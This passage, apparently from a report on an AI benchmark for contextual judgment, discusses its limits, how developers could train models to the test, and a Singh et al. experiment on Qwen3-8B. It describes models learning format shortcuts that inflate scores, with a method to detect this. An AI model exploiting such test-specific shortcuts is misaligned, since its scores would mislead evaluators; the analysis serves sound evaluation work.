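A written scenario makes relevant details easier to notice than they would be in real life. The text mentions only three kinds of thing on the table, including a dental retainer. In a real restaurant, the retainer would be one small object among hundreds in view, and nobody would have pointed it out. Adding irrelevant objects to the text would reduce this problem. Photographs or video would too, but they would also test visual perception, so a model could fail because it never saw the retainer.

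The design also leaves out situations that no writer thought of and situations where sensible people disagree. The eight-out-of-ten rule deliberately excludes disputed situations, although they include some of the hardest decisions in ordinary life. A separate set of disputed scenarios could test whether a model recognises that opinion is divided, but it would need to be marked differently. Because the benchmark contains equal numbers of each version, its scores also cannot show how often a model will make mistakes in ordinary use.

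Developers could train for the test even without seeing the hidden families. Singh and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 computer tasks each. One copy trained only on ordinary tasks, and the other trained on 4,000 ordinary tasks and a changed version of each. On a new set of changed tasks, the first copy solved 11.1 per cent and the second 29.5 per cent. This is real learning, since neither copy had seen the test tasks. But on changed tasks from a different benchmark, they solved only 2.7 and 5.0 per cent, so much of the gain may have been specific to one kind of task.

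A developer could similarly have a language model write thousands of scenarios in four versions. A model trained on them might learn to judge contexts better, but it might also learn shortcuts, such as that the last object in a short list is usually the one that matters, or that a vague phrase like "something hard" means it should ask. These shortcuts would also raise its scores on the hidden families, because those have the same format.

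To detect this, the testers could rewrite some hidden scenarios in a format they had never published, such as a chain of emails or a few lines in the middle of a long job. They could also add vague phrases that make no difference, such as "something hard" on a plate that is going to the kitchen anyway. If people did equally well on both versions but a model's selectivity fell from 0.80 to 0.55, the model would probably have learned more about the test than about judging context.
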